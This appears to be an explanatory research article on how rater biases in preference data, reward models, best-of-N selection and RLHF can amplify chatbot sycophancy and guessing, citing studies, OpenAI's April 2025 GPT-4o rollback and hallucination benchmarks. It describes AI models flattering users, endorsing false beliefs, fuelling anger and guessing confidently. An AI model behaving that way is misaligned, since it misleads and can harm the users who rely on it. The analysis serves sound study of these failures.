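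b_d = β + u_d

Here β is the bias that all the populations share, and u_d is the part peculiar to one of them, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. If the developer pools K independent populations equally, the average bias is

β + (u_1 + … + u_K) / K

The second part has variance τ²/K, which shrinks towards zero as K grows, while β stays the same. The table compares two cases, assuming that u_d is normally distributed (a bell curve).

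| | β = 0.3, τ = 0.1 | β = 0.1, τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Populations that lean the other way | 0.1% | 37% |
| Range that contains 95% of populations | 0.10 to 0.50 | −0.49 to 0.69 |
| Same range for averages of 25 populations | 0.26 to 0.34 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

In the first case, recruiting raters from many populations helps the developer very little, since almost every population leans the same way. In the second case, populations lean in different directions, so relying on one could produce a strong bias either way. Pooling ratings from many populations would protect against that, but it would still leave an average bias of about 0.1. A developer who could identify populations with almost no bias would do better to use only those.

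The calculation also assumes that the populations are independent. Annotators in 25 countries who read the same badly written instructions may all make the same mistake. If a developer's instructions add 0.2 to everyone's bias, β is 0.2 higher for that developer. The developer can remove the increase only by rewriting the instructions.

### How selection enlarges a small bias

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a chatbot write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Assume that quality q and the cue x are independent among the chatbot's answers, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model has learned the raters' bias exactly, so the reward is

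r = q + 0.3x

The variance of r is 1 + 0.3² = 1.09, so its standard deviation is about 1.044. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer has an expected reward of 2.51 × 1.044, or about 2.62. For an answer with reward r, the expected quality is r/1.09 and the expected amount of the cue is 0.3r/1.09. The winner is therefore, on average, about 2.40 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.72 above the mean in the cue.

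| Number of answers | Expected quality of the winner | Expected cue in the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 3.10 | 0.93 |

An answer at 0.72 has more of the cue than about 76% of the chatbot's unselected answers. The bias lowers quality only slightly from the 2.51 that the best of 100 would have averaged without it. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the selected answers are much better than before as well as longer or more assertive.

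The bias matters more when the answers are about equally good. If the standard deviation of quality were 0.3 instead of 1, the highest-rated of 100 answers would have an expected cue of 1.77, but its expected quality would be only 0.53 on the original scale.

The result also depends on the assumption that the cue is independent of quality. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.3, then selecting the best of 100 on quality alone raises length by 0.75 standard deviations. Longer answers after training therefore don't prove that the raters were biased. If the correlation is −0.3, perhaps because confident-sounding answers are often guesses, the raters' preference for quality offsets their bias and the cue doesn't increase on average.

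### When training increases sycophancy

RLHF changes the chatbot itself, unlike best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues analysed an idealised version, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s·r), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The strength s is larger when the developer optimises harder for reward and lets the chatbot move further from its starting point.

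For example, if a user states a false belief and every answer that endorses it gets a reward 0.3 higher than every answer that corrects it, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^(0.3s), which is about 4.5 when s is 5. A chatbot that endorsed the belief 20% of the time before training would endorse it 53% of the time afterwards, while one that started at 0.1% would stay below 0.5%. A shared bias therefore adds few wrong answers on questions that the chatbot already almost always answers correctly.

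In practice, endorsing and correcting answers each receive a range of rewards. Shapira and colleagues proved that sycophancy increases if endorsing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. With weak optimisation, comparing the average rewards of the two kinds is enough to tell whether sycophancy will increase. With strong optimisation, a few endorsing answers with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers have higher rewards on average.

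They also tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the belief received a higher average reward. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. In a separate comparison across all the questions, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than its predecessor.

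The 30% to 40% figure describes reward models, so it doesn't show how often people prefer a false answer. A reward model that lacks the relevant fact can't reward a correction for being correct, even if its raters never favoured agreement. Sycophantic behaviour also tended to increase with model size in work by Ethan Perez and colleagues. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites that work and also assumes that training can amplify annotators' biases.

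Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.3 would keep the endorsement rate at 20%. The correction is hard to apply because the developer needs a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the endorsement. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

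### Do reward models exaggerate human preferences?

The calculations above assume that a reward model copies its raters' bias exactly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by comparing reward models with people on five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote them again without the exaggeration, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with the scores from four reward models.

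People slightly disliked the five exaggerated features, which had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices. The average correlation with a reward model's choices was 0.36, meaning it tended to choose answers with these features. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% of the pairs for lists, which people also liked.

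Part of this disagreement may come from the method of counting. The researchers counted a reward model as favouring an answer if it scored that answer higher by any amount. A reward model that had learned a bias of exactly 0.3 would therefore favour the answer with the cue in 100% of otherwise equal pairs, while a majority of three raters with the same bias would choose it only 61% of the time. But the counting method can't explain why people and reward models leaned in opposite directions.

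The data used to train these reward models suggest another reason. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Technical terms in ordinary answers may often accompany real knowledge, so annotators could have chosen those answers for their content. A reward model that learned to associate jargon with quality would then score answers higher for jargon even where GPT-4o had added it for no reason, and so would have a bias that its raters did not have.

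For sycophancy, the reward models and people favoured the exaggerated version about equally often. But they disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs, so the similar rates don't mean that the reward models had learned when people like agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the chatbots GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The chatbots favoured the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models may judge differently, but these results are a reason to be cautious about Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that developers could avoid annotators' biases by using rules or AI models for feedback.

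The human figure of 50% is probably weak evidence about ordinary chatbot users. The participants were British and American crowdworkers who judged answers to other people's questions and had to justify their choices in detail.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models already favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the retraining widened that gap. The wider gap is a failure if human votes are the standard, but a developer who thought those votes were biased might want it.

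### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

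The update included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and to how the model used recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the rollback, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

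This could happen without any change in the users. Suppose a sycophantic answer loses 0.5 points on the main signal and gains 0.3 from users' clicks. If both signals have equal weight, the answer loses 0.1 points overall. If the clicks have 70% of the weight, it gains 0.06, and training starts to make such answers more common. The real weights are not public, but OpenAI's explanation implies a similar shift.

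User preferences also influenced the decision to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. Releasing whichever version users like best is a kind of best-of-N with whole models, so a bias in favour of agreement can affect the outcome a second time.

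The episode is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs-up signal. The episode also shows that a developer can notice and reverse such a change within days. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and be willing to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B results looked good.

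Developers can also give one model several personalities. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces software for measuring personality traits in models, mentions concerns about an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick whose answers on Chatbot Arena were verbose and full of emoji.

### Differences between current models

If raters' biases determined how chatbots behave, leading models should behave similarly, since their developers serve many of the same users and probably hire similar annotators. Guessing is a useful test of this because, in Hosking and colleagues' study, refusals lowered an answer's overall score more than any other kind of error. Raters like these would push every developer to train chatbots that guess rather than decline to answer.

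Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

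These differences would be obvious to anyone who checked the answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. A model that knew just as much but guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would have answered about 24% wrongly. A rater who couldn't check the answers would think the guessing model knew more, because it answered many more questions.

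The rate of guessing has also changed quickly between one company's models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had a rate of 88% on the original version of the test. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this change is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 75 points. Human raters are even less likely to have changed that much in a year.

Developers' other training choices may explain much of the variation. If an automatically graded training task gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises the model's expected score whenever the guess has some chance of being right. If the task instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Two developers with identical raters could therefore train models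 that guess at very different rates.

However, the hallucination rate doesn't measure tone. A wrong answer that begins with "I'm not sure, but" is still a guess, and a model that rarely guesses may sound too sure when it does answer. The results are therefore better evidence about whether raters' dislike of refusals determines a model's behaviour than about whether their liking for confidence does.

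*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a broader benchmark by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, also found large differences between models. It tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, which an AI judge scored for behaviour that would help or harm users. The models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how often they showed desirable behaviour and by 38.6 points in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour. A majority of human experts agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The benchmark covers much more than sycophancy, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that users' shared preferences make all chatbots harmful in the same way.

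Finished models can differ widely even if raters bias them all in the same direction, because developers can offset or add to that bias at other stages. To measure the raters' effect, researchers would need to test each company's model just before and just after training on human preferences. If guessing rose by a similar amount at every company, a shared rater bias would be a likely cause, even if the finished models ranged from 4% to 59%.
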